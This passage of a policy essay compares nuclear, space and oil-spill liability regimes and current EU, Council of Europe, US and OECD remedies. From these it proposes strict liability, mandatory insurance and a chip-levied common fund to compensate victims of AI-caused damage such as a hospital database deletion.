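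Canada also had an unusually easy case to prove, since nobody doubted whose satellite it was. It is much harder to tell who is responsible for deleting a hospital's database. Canada's claim was weaker on the type of loss, because the convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property. The debris hurt nobody, so the Soviet Union had room to dispute the clean-up costs. An AI treaty should list the cost of restoring computer systems as damage. It should also let injured people claim for themselves, because under the space convention they depend on a government being willing to claim for them.

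### Nuclear liability and its tiers

Under the nuclear conventions, victims claim against a company instead of a state. The Paris Convention, used mainly in western Europe, makes the operator of a plant liable for an accident regardless of fault and requires it to carry insurance or an equivalent guarantee. Victims don't have to work out whether a supplier or designer was to blame, because only the operator is liable to them. The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims. In return, states may cap what the operator pays.

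The current version has been in force since 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol to Amend the Paris Convention on Nuclear Third Party Liability*. The Brussels Supplementary Convention adds public money. With the minimum amounts in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol to amend the Convention of 31 January 1963* (2015), a loss of €3 billion would be divided as follows:

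| Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's insurer | €700 million | €700 million |
| The state where the plant is | €500 million | €1.2 billion |
| All member states together | €300 million | €1.5 billion |
| Nobody | €1.5 billion | €3 billion |

Under the treaty text, the €1.5 billion is the total and includes the operator's €700 million, although World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* describes it as an addition to that amount. Victims would therefore receive half their losses on average. When the money is likely to run out, a member state may set fair criteria for sharing it, such as paying for injuries before property, but it may not favour its own citizens or residents.

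Some states provide much more than the minimum. The amounts below come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

| Location of the power plant | Operator's insurance or other guarantee | Further public money | Available for a €3 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €700 million | €800 million | €1.5 billion |
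| Belgium | €1.2 billion | €300 million | €1.5 billion |
| Germany | €2.5 billion | €300 million | €2.8 billion; the operator owes the rest from its own assets |
| Netherlands | €1.2 billion | €2.3 billion | €3 billion; the total limit is €3.5 billion |

Finland sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability for damage within the country but caps it at €1.2 billion for damage abroad. An AI treaty should forbid such unequal treatment, because most of a model's victims may be abroad. China belongs to none of these conventions. When the agency last updated its entry, in 2011, a Chinese nuclear power plant's liability was capped at 300 million yuan, or roughly $40 million.

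The Brussels money generally covers only damage in member states. If AI rules copied this, state C would have to join before the attack for its hospitals to benefit. The time limits are more generous, allowing claims for up to 30 years after an accident for death or injury and 10 years for other damage. States may also set a shorter period of at least three years, counted from when the victim knew, or should have known, of the damage and who was liable. Counting from discovery would matter for AI, since Australia did not hear about the Medicare breach until 83 days later.

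Even when operators must hold a large amount of insurance or other security, it can cover only a small fraction of the compensation owed. Japan requires ¥120 billion for a large reactor and does not cap the operator's liability. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount, and the operator could pay only with government support.

**Sharing the cost between states.** Members divide the third tier by a formula, with 35% depending on each country's share of their combined GDP and 65% on its share of their reactor capacity. An AI fund could replace reactor capacity with computing power. The United States has about 26% of world GDP and, by the UN panel's figure, 75% of the computing power. China has about 17% and 15%. If every country joined:

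United States: 0.35 × 26% + 0.65 × 75% ≈ 58%

China: 0.35 × 17% + 0.65 × 15% ≈ 16%

For a €300 million tier, the United States would owe about €174 million and China €47 million. The countries that host the risk would pay the most, which is fair to the others but gives the United States another reason to stay out.

### What victims of AI can use now

The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, according to its explanatory report. States must give affected people enough information to seek these remedies and let them complain to a competent authority. But each state does this through its existing legal system and decides for itself which AI systems affect human rights significantly enough for the new duties to apply.

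The convention as adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) excludes national defence. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Norway will apply the convention's main duties directly to private companies, while the EU will rely on its AI Act and other EU law. None of this guarantees that a hospital in C could sue a developer in A.

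The Council of Europe's AI convention was not yet in force in October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, as Stoyanova notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified, in May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

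A new EU product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, whether or not they were at fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a defect caused the damage if the claimant shows that this is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

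If C were an EU member and the developer sold its model there, the families of the patients who died could use these rules. The hospitals could not, because only individuals can claim and the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes. The manufacturer can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could become important for AI because developers often cannot predict what their models will be able to do.

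A second directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 to cover AI liability, would have helped the hospitals more. It covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, and would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a developer's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospitals therefore still depend on national negligence law, with the problems of proof described above.

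In the United States, people harmed by AI mostly rely on state negligence and product liability law. Senators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about the models. Neither bill would create a compensation fund.

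More than 50 governments, including the United States but not China, have promised to promote the OECD's guidelines for responsible business. Each must run a contact point where anyone, including people abroad, can complain about a company. The contact point can offer mediation and publish recommendations, but it cannot order a company to pay compensation or even to take part in mediation.

The OECD reported that about half of the complaints its contact points accepted for further examination between 2011 and 2015 ended in an agreement. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, looked at 250 complaints that communities and non-governmental organisations had filed since 2000, including those that contact points rejected. It found that about 14% had led to some beneficial result and about 1% had directly improved conditions for the victims. OECD Watch's measures are closer to redress than the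 OECD's count of agreements. These figures are more than ten years old and do not concern AI, but the contact points still have no power to award money.

### Strict liability, insurance and a common fund

Under strict liability, the hospitals would not have to prove that a developer was careless, which outsiders can rarely do without the developer's internal records. Strict liability would also encourage developers to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. Developers can object that they would be paying for other people's crimes. The nuclear rules partly address this by letting an operator recover the money from someone who caused the accident on purpose. A developer is better placed than a hospital to find the customer who misused its model, although that customer may be unable to pay.

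Strict liability might also discourage small companies and useful products. A treaty could limit it to models that exceed a compute threshold or have shown a dangerous capability in testing, and leave the rest to ordinary law. It could also cap the amount a developer owes, as the nuclear conventions do. But a cap weakens the incentive to be careful, since a developer whose liability is capped at €1 billion has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that. The cap should therefore not apply if the developer broke a safety rule or concealed a test result.

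A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor users or switch the model off. Holding it liable indefinitely for whatever strangers do with the model could end open publication, which would harm research and countries that depend on free models. But if the developer is never liable, victims will often have nobody to sue. A reasonable compromise would make the developer liable if it published the model without the required tests or despite a known dangerous capability. A common fund could compensate victims in other cases.

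A right to compensation is of little use if the developer is bankrupt, so developers should have to carry insurance before they release a covered model. Insurers would then have a reason to examine safety practices and charge careless developers more. But they have little past data for setting premiums, and one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once. Some American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies.

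Governments had a similar problem with nuclear power and accepted part of the risk themselves. The United States also makes reactor owners insure one another. After a serious accident, every owner must contribute, which would raise about $16 billion from roughly 95 reactors. To match that, five AI developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion. The largest could probably afford it, but a start-up could not, so contributions would have to depend on a company's size.

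**A common fund** could pay victims even when nobody can prove whose model was responsible. The hospitals in C would need to show only that an AI system had caused the damage. Oil shipping has a similar international fund. If a spill costs more than the shipowner's liability limit, the fund pays additional compensation, using money from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea.

An AI fund could charge the owners of large clusters, who would already be on the authority's chip register. To raise €1 billion over five years from the equivalent of 15 million H100s:

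€1 billion ÷ 5 ÷ 15 million ≈ €13 per chip a year

A site with 100,000 chips would pay about €1.3 million a year, or €13 per chip, which is very little compared with a chip's price of about $30,000. If the developer's insurance and the state that licensed it each provided another €1 billion, the three sources would cover the whole loss in C. The treaty would have to specify which state pays when the developer and the servers are in different countries.

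A flat charge could make careful companies pay for careless ones, so the fund could charge less after a good independent audit and recover its payments from any developer later found to be at fault. A harder problem is that the fund's managers might be slow to blame the few American companies that finance it. The managers' jobs should therefore not depend on those companies or the US government, and claimants should be able to appeal to an independent tribunal.

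The UN set up a commission to compensate victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. To handle the large number of claims, the commission set standard amounts and accepted simpler evidence for most individual claims. By 2022 it had paid $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. The money came from Iraq's oil exports, which the Security Council could control.

A claims body can do much less without a source of money. The register of damage for Ukraine now accepts claims for loss of access to healthcare, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026), but it only records claims and evidence and does not pay compensation. An AI fund should collect its charges before the first disaster. It should then make a first payment within weeks, because a hospital may not survive years of argument over which company's model deleted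 its records.
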